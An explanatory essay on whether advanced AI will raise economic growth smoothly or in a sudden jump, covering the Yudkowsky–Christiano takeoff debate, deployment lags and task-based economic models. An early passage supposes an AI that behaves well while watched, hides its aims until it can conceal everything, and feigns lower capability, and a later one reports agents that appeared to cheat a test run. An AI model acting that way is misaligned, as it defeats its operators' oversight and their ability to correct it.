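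Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor was a reply to Christiano's claim that before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but asked how long before, since the gap might be only a month or an hour. Both men accepted that an AI able to explode in power within two hours would come after one that needed two years. They disagreed about whether the slower one would arrive more than two years earlier. If it didn't, the faster one would overtake it before the slower explosion finished.

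In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander found the comparison with a reactor confusing. A reactor fizzles when it loses neutrons faster than it makes them, but an AI doesn't lose the improvements it has already made, so any AI that can keep improving itself is above the critical point, and the only question is how fast it improves. The comparison works better if rising difficulty takes the place of lost neutrons. If each improvement makes an AI 10% better at research, progress slows down when the next improvement is 20% harder to find and speeds up when it is only 5% harder. Alexander also doubted that AI would go from doing almost none of the work of AI research to doing all of it. Some laboratories have interns who do most of the work and a brilliant professor who solves the few problems they can't, so it is clearly possible to be capable of only two thirds of the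 work.

An AI's incentives could create a different sort of threshold. If an AI with aims of its own can hide only 95% of what it does, its operators will probably catch it, so it does best to behave well and wait. Once it can hide everything, it can act on those aims, so a slight improvement in concealment could change its behaviour completely. Such an AI might also pretend to be less capable than it was, in which case, as Alexander noted, growth would be slower than expected until it stopped pretending.

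### What could be tested before the break

The claims about firms, regulation and output are ordinary economic claims, and they would look wrong if AI spread quickly through manufacturing, medicine and construction, or if combinations of narrow systems produced new kinds of business on a large scale. When Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a figure, they discussed growth of 10% in a year. Yudkowsky said that if such growth clearly came from AI rather than from a pandemic recovery, it would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true, but he added that it was also possible under his own view.

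Evidence that would support the break is harder to identify. Christiano argued that if a system able to end the world could appear suddenly, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. By the end of the conversation, he had concluded that Yudkowsky expected few such products because of regulation and general sluggishness. That removes the most obvious test, because the obstacles that keep output on trend would also keep a sudden gain in capability from showing up in revenue.

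Shulman suggested looking at capabilities directly. He would think Yudkowsky was right if AI performance at programming or university-level competition mathematics jumped far above its trend because of a single discovery rather than more spending on computing. Yudkowsky agreed that such jumps were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, though he didn't specifically predict them for the next three years. Even such a jump would show only that AI progress can be abrupt, not that competence in many fields arrives together or that a system with such broad competence can soon do without the human economy. Those last two are beliefs about general intelligence, which growth figures from the years before AGI cannot confirm.

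Some people accept only one half of the argument. Dourado expects output to stay near its trend and predicts no break. Shulman expects AI that broadly matches people to set off an explosion in capabilities within a year, but thinks AI will produce a great deal of economic value before then. He expects AI's effect on the economy to grow faster than its abilities, because more capable systems can increasingly manage their own introduction and depend less on people to do the remaining work. Another ten years of ordinary growth would count against Shulman's view, but would fit Dourado's and Yudkowsky's equally well.

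## Two views of slow deployment: it stores up a jump, or it spreads the change over decades

Output can also stay on trend because firms take years to put AI to use, even where the law allows it. Some people who accept this expect the unused gains to build up and then arrive all at once. Others expect the gains to arrive gradually over decades, however fast AI companies improve their systems.

### Why the gains might arrive together

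Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, explained in *Situational Awareness* (2024) how the gains could accumulate. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes after arriving. It had read none of the company's documents, could work on a problem for only the equivalent of a few minutes, and couldn't use a computer as a person does.

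Aschenbrenner called the removal of such handicaps "unhobbling", and thought it might not require a much better underlying model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that further training and better tools raised GPT-4's score on a set of practical tasks from 5% to nearly 40%, with the same base model. Once all three handicaps were gone, he thought, a company could hire a "drop-in remote worker" that would read the company's messages, use its ordinary software and work independently for weeks to finish a project.

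Until drop-in AI workers arrive, firms face a lot of what Aschenbrenner called "schlep", the tedious work of changing procedures and building connections to make a half-capable model useful. A drop-in worker would need much less of it. Aschenbrenner called it plausible that the schlep will take longer than the unhobbling that turns models into drop-in workers. Most firms would then still be fitting in the older models when the drop-in worker arrives, and "the jump in economic value generated could be somewhat discontinuous". He compared this to a sonic boom, in which an aircraft catches up with its own sound waves and they reach the listener all at once.

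Suppose an insurer starts a four-year project to have a chatbot sort its claims. It redesigns its forms, rebuilds its database and retrains its staff. In the third year a system comes out that can read the old forms and use the old database. The insurer has gained nothing yet, and a rival that did nothing can start using the new system on the same day. A manager who expects this may sensibly wait, which adds to the gains that AI could already deliver but hasn't. But some of the preparation, such as tidying records and deciding who may see them, would help with either system, and firms that did it will benefit earlier.

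Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, also expected a jump, but he attributed the delay to the models' limitations. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models for small podcast jobs, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing and remembering small things, but a model might pick up his preferences during a session and lose them when it ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

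Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher he had interviewed, thought white-collar work would be automated within five years even if progress stopped. Patel expected "a huge discontinuity" in the value of models once they could learn on the job. Copies of a model could work in thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned, so one system would in effect learn every job at once.

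Six months later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel dismissed the slow-deployment explanation as "cope", an excuse for models that weren't good enough. He borrowed an argument from Byrnes, who had asked how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy immediately. Patel thought an AI that matched them could do the same, and that firms would find it easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's files in minutes, and employers, who struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, could copy an AI that had already done the job well. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel thought AI companies' revenue was about ten thousand times too low for models that could do such work.

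If today's models are missing an essential ability, firms have not left large gains unused, and a jump in growth would require that ability to arrive suddenly. Patel doesn't think it will. He expects one company to release a weak form of on-the-job learning, its competitors to copy and improve it, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. By 2030 he expects AI revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, with much knowledge work still beyond what AI can do. That forecast is closer to smooth acceleration than to a jump.

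One reply to Patel's June post was that some simple additional training would probably fix AI's problems with the podcast tasks, but nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product. If so, Patel's office was a case of slow deployment. Another reply came from someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. He thought that once this happened, abilities that had seemed as far off as 2032 would arrive within a year. That would make Aschenbrenner's jump more likely, because firms would have less time to integrate earlier systems.

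Daniel Kokotajlo, who searched the historical record for fast doublings of world output, argued in a 2020 essay that GDP is a poor measure of AI progress because AI in the laboratory could be years ahead of AI in firms. He argued that the point of no return, after which people can do little to prevent a disaster caused by AI, could come before growth accelerates. An AI that was excellent at breaking into computers or designing weapons could change who holds power without first making steel mills more productive. In that case, Christiano's doubling test could describe the economy correctly without giving any useful warning.

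### Why the gains might take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, set out the opposing view in a 2025 essay and then in a newsletter, both called AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go, and the last is the hardest to predict because it often requires many people to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

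Their central claim is that better AI will not remove these limits, because most of them lie outside the AI. In medical research, for example, an AI could know more than any doctor, but society would still not let it run large experiments on people, so it could not do all of a medical researcher's job. Improving its own design would not change this.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep improving quickly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and they told their new sympathisers that they had misunderstood it. Neither a poor release nor a breakthrough should count as evidence for or against their forecast. Their view is consistent, but only evidence about how AI spreads can test it.

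In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they applied this to the drop-in worker. They were "extremely skeptical" that any AI agent would let firms skip testing it and fitting it into their work. They argued that general ability doesn't make a product reliable in a particular job, and that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, which most people find easy. They expected AI to become good enough for most tasks at very different times in different industries, so the gains would not all arrive at once. They said AGI might eventually bring growth of 10% a year, but only if people removed obstacles throughout the economy, since the weakest sector would hold back the rest.

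Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's work on self-driving, reached a similar forecast from the growth record. He told Patel in October 2025 that he expected growth to stay at about 2% a year. He had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in the GDP figures and couldn't find them, because each spread so gradually that its effect blended into the existing curve. Patel objected that earlier inventions were tools for workers, while AGI would be the worker. Karpathy answered that computers had also taken over work from people, and that Patel was assuming a complete system would appear all at once.

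Growth might have fallen without computers, so the record doesn't show that they contributed nothing. The 2% trend already includes the effect of a major new technology every few decades. Karpathy's forecast will therefore be right if AI adds roughly as much each year as earlier technologies did. If AI adds several times as much, the forecast will be wrong even if AI spreads no faster than they did.

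Narayanan and Kapoor admit two exceptions. They think AI that can improve itself without limit could cause some discontinuities, and that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone builds it. In a May 2026 post, they added that attackers can use AI to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They thereby concede part of Kokotajlo's case, because AI could then do serious damage while economic output was still on trend.

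### Do better systems shorten the wait?

The two views differ on whether more capable AI requires less reorganisation. If it does, the lag in deployment shrinks as AI improves, and firms can catch up quickly. But if the lag comes from laws, habits and institutions, it stays roughly the same however good the AI becomes.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that AI could learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing work inside real organisations, and that this sets the speed limit. Ajeya Cotra asked whether AI might instead learn such things in areas where data is easy to collect and then apply them elsewhere. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gave self-driving cars, which took decades, as an example of the limit.

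Patel and Narayanan both think the difficulty is that AI has to learn how each workplace operates, which it was bad at in 2025. Patel thinks a future model will learn this as easily as a new employee does. If he is right, Narayanan's limit becomes much weaker, because the model would learn from its work at each firm that uses it.

But learning the job is only part of the lag. Skilled immigrants can start work quickly because employers already have contracts, managers, insurance and vacancies designed for people, though a foreign surgeon usually has to qualify again before operating. A drop-in AI worker could use the same software and attend the same meetings as a person, but somebody would still have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. And an economy that absorbs a steady flow of immigrants might not be able to absorb a hundred million new workers in a year, because they would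 need customers and equipment.

The use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, suggests that better systems can remove some of the lag. AI as Normal Technology reported that almost a year after OpenAI added these models, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as evidence that people change their habits slowly. But GPT-5 then began choosing the right model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Changing how a hospital works is far harder than changing a menu in an app, so this supports Aschenbrenner's view only for delays caused by inconvenience.

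The other case is an operating system that Google said in May 2026 a team of AI agents had built from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had added safeguards after the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run. They still accepted that agents could now work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker needed this ability among others, and it arrived before the others were complete. People had to specify and supervise the work in great detail, so some of the schlep had moved from building connections to writing instructions.

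If AI continues to gain these abilities separately, firms will have time to use each one, and the jump will break up into smaller steps. A sharp jump would happen only if the last missing ability were one that the others are of little use without. Learning on the job could be such an ability, because an employee who forgets everything overnight is of limited use, however clever or diligent.

### An eight-year lag, fixed and shrinking

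Suppose AI capability doubles every year and firms take eight years to bring a new system into wide use. In year 8, firms are using the systems that laboratories had in year 0, while the laboratories' latest system is 256 times as capable. Suppose also that each doubling raises output by 0.5% once in wide use, and that output would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

If the lag stays at eight years, firms take up one doubling a year and growth stays at 2.5%. Suppose instead that new systems need less and less reorganisation from year 9, so that the lag falls by two years every year until it reaches the two years that regulators and auditors need in any case.

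| Year | Latest laboratory system | In wide use, fixed lag | Growth, fixed lag | Shrinking lag | In wide use, shrinking lag | Growth, shrinking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 1 | 2.5% | 8 years | 1 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 512 | 2 | 2.5% | 6 years | 8 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4 | 2.5% | 4 years | 64 | 3.5% |
| 11 | 2,048 | 8 | 2.5% | 2 years | 512 | 3.5% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 16 | 2.5% | 2 years | 1,024 | 2.5% |

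If the lag shrinks over three years, firms take up three doublings a year, one new and two from the backlog. If a drop-in worker instead cut the lag from eight years to two in a single year, firms would take up seven doublings that year and output would grow by about 5.6%. Either way, output ends up about 3% higher than with a fixed lag. Growth then returns to 2.5%, because firms can work through the backlog only once.

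The result is very different if each doubling of capability also doubles what AI adds to output. Suppose that AI in wide use adds 0.1% to output in year 8. Cutting the lag to two years in year 9 would make that contribution jump to 12.8% within a year. But growth would also explode if the lag stayed at eight years. AI would add 0.2% in year 9, 0.4% in year 10 and about 26% by year 16, when it would raise output by about 11% in a single year, on top of the ordinary 2% growth. The lag delays the explosion but doesn't flatten it. Having some firms adopt in two years and others in thirty wouldn't flatten it either, because total use would still double every year as long as the mix of firms stayed the same.

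So slow deployment alone doesn't guarantee gradual growth. For growth to be gradual, either later systems must take longer to integrate than earlier ones did, or AI's value must rise much more slowly than its capability. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect slower growth in value. They find that AI mostly speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints slow the rest. In law, competition can also cancel the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many documents, neither side is better off and the court has more to read.

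## How output responds when people do the remaining tasks

Even in firms that adopt AI at once, its effect on output depends on the work it leaves to people. Ngo and Yudkowsky both expected people to fill the gaps but drew different conclusions from it, and a standard economic model shows what each of them has to assume. The version here holds the number of workers, the stock of machines and the state of science fixed, so that only AI's part in the work can change. (In reality investment and research would respond too, which is a separate source of growth.)

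### Output as an average of tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine tasks into output with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For *n* equally important tasks it is:

Y = [(y₁^r + y₂^r + … + yₙ^r) / n]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, y₁ is the amount of task 1 that workers or machines do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms increase their use of it relative to the other by roughly σ × 10%.

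The formula is a kind of average. When σ is very large, it is the ordinary average, and doing twice as much of half the tasks raises output as much as doing 50% more of all of them. As σ approaches zero, the average approaches the smallest of the y's, so only the scarcest task matters. Whenever σ is below one, output stays finite even if machines do unlimited amounts of some tasks.

In the strictest case, σ is zero and production needs every task in fixed proportion. For example, a factory's product might take 100 tasks of an hour each. With one worker on each task, the factory makes one unit an hour. AI then takes over 50 of the tasks and does them for free. If the 50 freed workers join the 50 who are still busy, each remaining task has two workers and the factory makes two units an hour. In general, output is 1/(1 − *s*) times its original level, where *s* is the share of tasks that AI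 does.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if freed workers move to other tasks | Output if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1 |
| 15% | 1.18 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 |

People do all the remaining tasks in both columns, and output grows more smoothly when workers freed by AI move to those tasks. If a freed worker can't do any other task, the factory makes one unit an hour until AI can do the hundredth task, and then nothing limits output. Output can therefore break suddenly from its earlier trend without a sudden advance in AI.

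Even when people move freely to the remaining tasks, most of the gain comes late. Automating the first 50 tasks adds one unit an hour, the next 40 adds eight, and the next nine adds 90. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes that growth speeds up a lot only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

At 100% the formula gives infinite output, because it leaves out the computing power AI needs. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) includes this requirement and finds that once AI does all the bottleneck work, output rises in proportion to the available computing power. People then add to output only by saving some of the computing power that AI would need to do their work. Restrepo also thinks that some work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is not a bottleneck. If so, growth could take off before AI does all work.

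To see how the smooth column looks from year to year, suppose AI takes over one more percentage point of tasks every year and people move to the remaining tasks immediately. Output grows by about 1% a year at first and 2% a year when AI does half the tasks. It grows by 11% in the year the share goes from 90% to 91%, by 25% between 95% and 96%, and by 100% between 98% and 99%. This path passes Christiano's doubling test, because output doubles in the four years before the share reaches 96%, and the first one-year doubling begins two years later, at 98%. The gap is still two years if the share rises by two or five points a year, although both doublings happen sooner.

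So Ngo's argument for smoothness holds in this model as long as people can move to the remaining tasks and the share of tasks that AI can do rises steadily. If a single new system raised that share from 50% to 90% in a year, output would rise fivefold that year, however quickly people moved.

### How freely people can move

Real workers fall somewhere between the two columns. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, includes both extremes: workers who can move to any remaining task and workers whose skills fit only one. When people are slow to move, the remaining tasks hold output back more. If retraining takes five years, for example, output at 50% automation will be between one and two for a while, and it will keep rising even if AI stops improving.

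Restrepo describes the same range by how portable skills are, from one universal skill to a separate skill for each kind of work. Between these extremes, output also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Suppose half of all tasks are office work and half are manual, and people can change tasks within their half but can't cross over. If AI takes over 80% of the office tasks and no manual ones, office workers can do five times as much of their remaining tasks, but output stays at 1 because the amount of manual work hasn't changed. If AI takes over the same share of all tasks, 40%, but spread evenly across both halves, output rises to 1.67.

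Systems that work only with text and software are closer to the lopsided case. They could transform offices while physical work in warehouses and on building sites limited total output. A later advance in robotics would ease that limit, and total output would then gain from office automation that had happened years before.

Economists have mostly modelled workers as either completely free to shift effort among the tasks in their job or unable to shift it at all. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) sorts models of work by this flexibility and finds very few in between. In most recent papers about AI, economists assume that people can shift effort, which favours a gradual effect on growth.

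### Easier substitution, and AI that still costs something

The strict case may exaggerate the bottlenecks, since firms can often manage with a bit less of a scarce task. With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1. The tasks that AI does for free then drop out of the sum, because an unlimited amount raised to the power −1 is zero. Each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as much work as before, and the formula gives an output of 1/(1 − *s*)². If people couldn't move to the remaining tasks, output would be 1/(1 − *s*). Moving people multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*) whatever the elasticity.

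Tasks that AI takes over still need some human labour, because somebody has to instruct the system and check the results. If each one needs a tenth of the labour it used to, output in the strict case is 1/(1 − 0.9*s*), and it can never rise more than tenfold. The table below assumes that people always move to the remaining tasks.

| Share automated | Strict case, AI free | Elasticity 0.5, AI free | Strict case, AI ten times cheaper | Elasticity 0.5, AI ten times cheaper |
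|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 15% | 1.18 | 1.38 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 10 | 10 |

The cost of AI affects output much more when nearly all tasks are automated than when few are. With up to 15% of tasks automated, the columns for the strict case are almost the same. At 99%, free AI gives more than ten times the output of AI that costs a tenth as much as people. If AI costs a tenth as much as people and another percentage point of tasks is automated each year, growth in the strict case never exceeds about 9%. The late explosion in growth therefore requires AI that is close to free or keeps getting cheaper at the tasks it already does.

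A higher elasticity raises output at every stage of automation. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives free-AI figures of 2.7 at half automation and about 27 at 90%, between those in the strict column and the 0.5 column. They infer this elasticity from studies of how easily machines as a whole replace labour as a whole. The average estimate in one review of those studies is 0.3, and estimates in other recent work range from 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because they include the effect of machines taking over tasks from people.

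Jones and Tonetti also looked at computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on computing as it got cheaper. This is good evidence that computing has complemented other work so far, but weaker evidence about AI, which could replace some of the work that computers needed people for.

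The tables leave out how AI takes over a task. They treat it as free, or ten times cheaper, from its first day. Jones and Tonetti prove that if a machine's cost at some task falls gradually, firms switch when the machine costs exactly as much as a worker, and at that moment the switch adds nothing to growth. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine goes on improving and the worker mostly doesn't. They estimate that US machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its total factor productivity growth up to 2023. (The authors used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out when firms automated which tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

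This makes jumps less likely than the tables suggest. AI could take over many tasks in the same month without any jump in output if it cost about as much as people at each of them. Automation is gradual in Jones and Tonetti's sense when price is the last obstacle to using AI. It is abrupt when the last obstacle is quality, because a system that has been cheap for years saves most of the cost on the day firms trust it enough to switch, as happened when the bookkeeping system became accurate enough to satisfy the auditors.

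### When one poor step spoils the product

The discussion so far has been about how much of a task people do, but in many jobs how well they do it matters more. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the result. The theory is named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, trace the same mechanism back to a 1957 paper by William Shockley on research productivity. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives everyday examples, such as a drummer who keeps time for most of a song but not all of it.

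In Kremer's model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a product takes 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, only 36% of the products work. Raising each step's success rate to 99% more than doubles that share, to 82%, and raising it to 99.9% brings the share to 98%. The share of working products rises steeply as the steps improve, but it doesn't jump at any point.

Improvements in AI can raise output less when people do the step that AI does worst. Suppose a product works only if all ten steps in making it succeed, and AI succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them and 50% of the time at the tenth. Then 46% of the products work. If a person does the tenth step and succeeds 99% of the time, 90% work. Better AI at the tenth step would then add very little, because the person already prevents most of the failures there.

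The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* points out that the model also assumes several less skilled workers can't replace one highly skilled worker. This is often untrue of AI, because a firm can run a cheap system ten times and keep the attempt that worked, if somebody can tell which one did. When checking is easy, a low success rate therefore reduces output much less than Kremer's multiplication suggests.

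Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. They call this the "focus" mechanism. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can think harder about strategy. People can also fill gaps this way, even if nobody changes jobs.

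Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to adopt several tools together, even when the tools improve smoothly. For example, suppose a lawyer splits the day equally between documents, legal research and strategy. The quality of the lawyer's work on each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and a case is worth $1,000 times the product of the three qualities, or $37. If AI does the documents with a quality of 0.5, the lawyer can spend half the day on each of the other two tasks, and a case is worth $125. If AI also does the research with a quality of 0.5, the lawyer can spend the whole day on strategy, and a case is worth $250.

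Now suppose each tool costs $100 per case.

| Quality of the AI tools | Left over with no tools | With one tool | With both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | $37 | $20 | $30 |
| 0.50 | $37 | $25 | $50 |

The lawyer buys neither tool at a quality of 0.48 but both at 0.50. One tool alone isn't worth its price at either quality. A tiny improvement in AI can therefore trigger a sudden reorganisation of work. The lawyer gains little from it, however, because $200 of the $250 pays for the tools, and at the switching point the lawyer is equally well off with or without them.

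Whether total output jumps depends on what the tools cost to run. If they use up $200 worth of electricity, chips and support staff, the economy gains no more than the lawyer does. If they cost almost nothing to run, most of the $200 is income for the AI company, and total output jumps. Firms wait until a tool is worth its price, so the further the price is above the running cost, the more the economy gains when they switch.

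### Chains of steps

Work usually comes in a sequence of steps, and their order affects how much of it a firm can hand over to AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm whose product needs every step in fixed proportion. For example, a data scientist defines a question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do one step, with the data scientist checking the result. It could also find the data, build the analysis and draft the report in one go, which the paper calls an AI chain, and the data scientist would check only the report.

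A chain saves checking, but if any step fails, the whole chain fails and the AI has to start again. The expected human time is the time needed to instruct the AI and check the last step once, divided by the chance that every step succeeds. Chaining can make it worthwhile to give AI a step it does badly. In one of the paper's examples, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time, and doing that step by hand would take less time. But stopping the chain for a person would also mean doing the time-consuming step before it by hand. Giving all three steps to AI takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if each step is assigned separately to a person or AI, depending on which option takes less time for that step.

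Another example concerns whether change will be sudden. A job has a hard step that takes six hours by hand, followed by an easy step that takes eight. Instructing the AI and checking its work takes 3.5 hours for the hard step and four for the easy one. Over time, the AI gets better at both steps.

| AI's success rate, easy step | Success rate, hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Hours of human work |
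|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 0% | People do both | 14.0 |
| 70% | 2% | AI does the easy step | 11.7 |
| 90% | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 95% | 57% | AI does both in a chain | 7.4 |
| 98% | 80% | AI does both in a chain | 5.1 |
| 100% | 100% | AI does both in a chain | 4.0 |

The firm reorganises the job twice, when AI's success rate on the easy step reaches 50% and again at about 92%. At each point the old and new arrangements take equally long, so switching doesn't cause a jump in the hours needed. But just above 92%, a small improvement in the success rate saves almost 30 times as many hours as the same improvement just below it. If the success rate rose by one percentage point a year, output per hour would grow by less than 0.5% in the year before it reached 92%, and by about 14% in the year it rose from 93% to 94%. So for this firm, smooth progress in AI causes a sudden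 rise in the growth rate without a sudden rise in output.

The order of the steps matters as well as their number. In another example, a four-step job has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. The firm uses no AI when the two kinds alternate. If the suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both, and the job takes 24 units of time instead of 28. When a person does a step in the middle of a sequence, somebody has to check the work at one more point, so a job with many such steps may gain little from AI until AI can do them too.

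Demirer and colleagues looked for chains by combining data on how people use Anthropic's models with lists of the steps in various jobs and business processes. AI does neighbouring steps together far more often than chance would predict. It is also more likely to do a step when it does the steps around it, even when similar steps are compared, and firms use AI less where the suitable steps are scattered. The researchers had a language model order the tasks in each occupation, but they found the same clustering in business processes that practitioners had ordered. These results support the idea that AI works in chains, but they don't show that firms reorganise suddenly. Testing that would require data that follow the same firms as AI improves.

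In *Workflows and Automation*, the economist Philip Trammell gives another reason to expect the gains from automation to come late. Doing one task often makes a person better at related tasks, and a person who hands it over loses that advantage. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes Trammell on programmers who let a language model write their code. If they used to spend half their time writing code and half debugging it, and they are half as fast at debugging code they didn't write, the model saves them no time. Automating the debugging too would save all of their time. Trammell therefore expects automating the second half of a job to matter much more than automating the first.

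Moving people to the remaining tasks raises output only if they stay good at those tasks, and sometimes they keep those skills by doing the tasks that AI could take over. This weakens what looked like the strongest part of the argument that AI's effect on growth will be gradual.

These thresholds differ between jobs and firms because their steps, wages and checking costs differ. Suppose 100 firms have thresholds spread evenly between success rates of 90% and 100%. If AI's success rate rises by one percentage point a year, ten firms reorganise each year and the combined effect is fairly smooth. If a new model raises the rate from 92% to 98% overnight, 60 firms cross their thresholds at once. Such simultaneous crossings are more likely than with earlier machinery because many firms use the same few models, although the firms would still need time to reorganise.

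### When a small saving stops being small

A much simpler way to estimate AI's effect on output, without a model of tasks, is to multiply the share of costs that firms spend on some kind of work by the percentage AI saves on it. If the work makes up 5% of costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, output rises by about 0.5%. This method applies a 1978 theorem by the economist Charles Hulten, and Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity is based on it.

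The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which labour and materials already go where they are worth most. Moving a little labour from one use to another then makes almost no difference to output, so a small saving is worth only as much as the resources it saves. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that, for small changes, it therefore doesn't matter how easily one input replaces another or whether workers can move.

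But large changes alter the shares themselves. Baqaee and Farhi illustrate this with Walmart and the electricity industry, which each had sales of about 4% of US GDP. Hulten's theorem implies that a given fall in productivity in either one would reduce GDP by the same amount. But shoppers can go to other stores, while almost every business needs electricity. As electricity became scarce, its price and its share of spending would rise, and each further fall in supply would reduce output more than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this effect nearly tripled the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s, from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%.

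When productivity rises instead, output changes by less than fixed spending shares would imply. If inputs are complements, a task that gets cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending, so making it cheaper still adds less to output. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, making the same 5% of tasks 10% more productive raises output by 0.46% if people can't move and 0.47% if they can, close to the 0.48% that fixed shares would give. Making those tasks 100 times more productive raises output by only 5% if people can't move and 10% if they can, compared with 26% under fixed shares. The theorem is exact for changes of any size only if the elasticity is one, because the shares then stay constant.

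Baqaee and Farhi also find that slow-improving sectors have taken up a growing share of US spending, which lowered cumulative total factor productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. Within a sector they find the opposite, because customers can easily switch suppliers. A firm that gains a lot from AI can take business from its rivals, so its gain raises output by more than its original share of sales would suggest, though the bottlenecks between sectors remain.

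The changing shares also explain why the gains in the strict case come so late. When people do all 100 tasks, each accounts for 1% of costs, so automating one saves 1%. Once AI does 90 of them for free, each of the remaining ten accounts for 10% of costs, so automating one saves 10%. Hulten's rule gives the correct saving in both cases if the shares are up to date. A forecast that applies today's shares to much better AI will overestimate the gain from making cheap tasks cheaper and underestimate the gain from automating the last tasks that people do.

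## When investment and research feed back into growth

The tables in the last section hold the number of machines and the state of science fixed, so a gain from AI raises output only once. In real economies, firms spend some of the extra income on more machines, and researchers use better AI to find the next improvement. If these feedback loops are strong enough, AI that does only part of the work can raise the growth rate as well as the level of output. Economists largely agree on how the loops work, but not on how much the tasks still left to humans weaken them.

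### More machines

Suppose machines earn 36% of all income, and an advance makes every machine 1% more productive. Output rises by 0.36% at once. If firms always reinvest the same share of output, they end up with 0.36% more machines, which raise output by another 0.13%. The machines bought with that extra output add 0.05%. Each further round adds less, and the total gain, including the initial 0.36%, approaches 0.56%. Reinvestment therefore makes the gain about 50% larger but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

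The additions shrink because machines need people to work with. When machines earn more of the income, they shrink more slowly:

| Machines' share of income | Gain at once from 1% better machines | Gain after reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| 60% | 0.60% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 0.80% | 4% |
| 95% | 0.95% | 19% |

But machines can do most tasks without accounting for most of the income, because the tasks they make cheaper take up a shrinking share of spending, as happened with computing.

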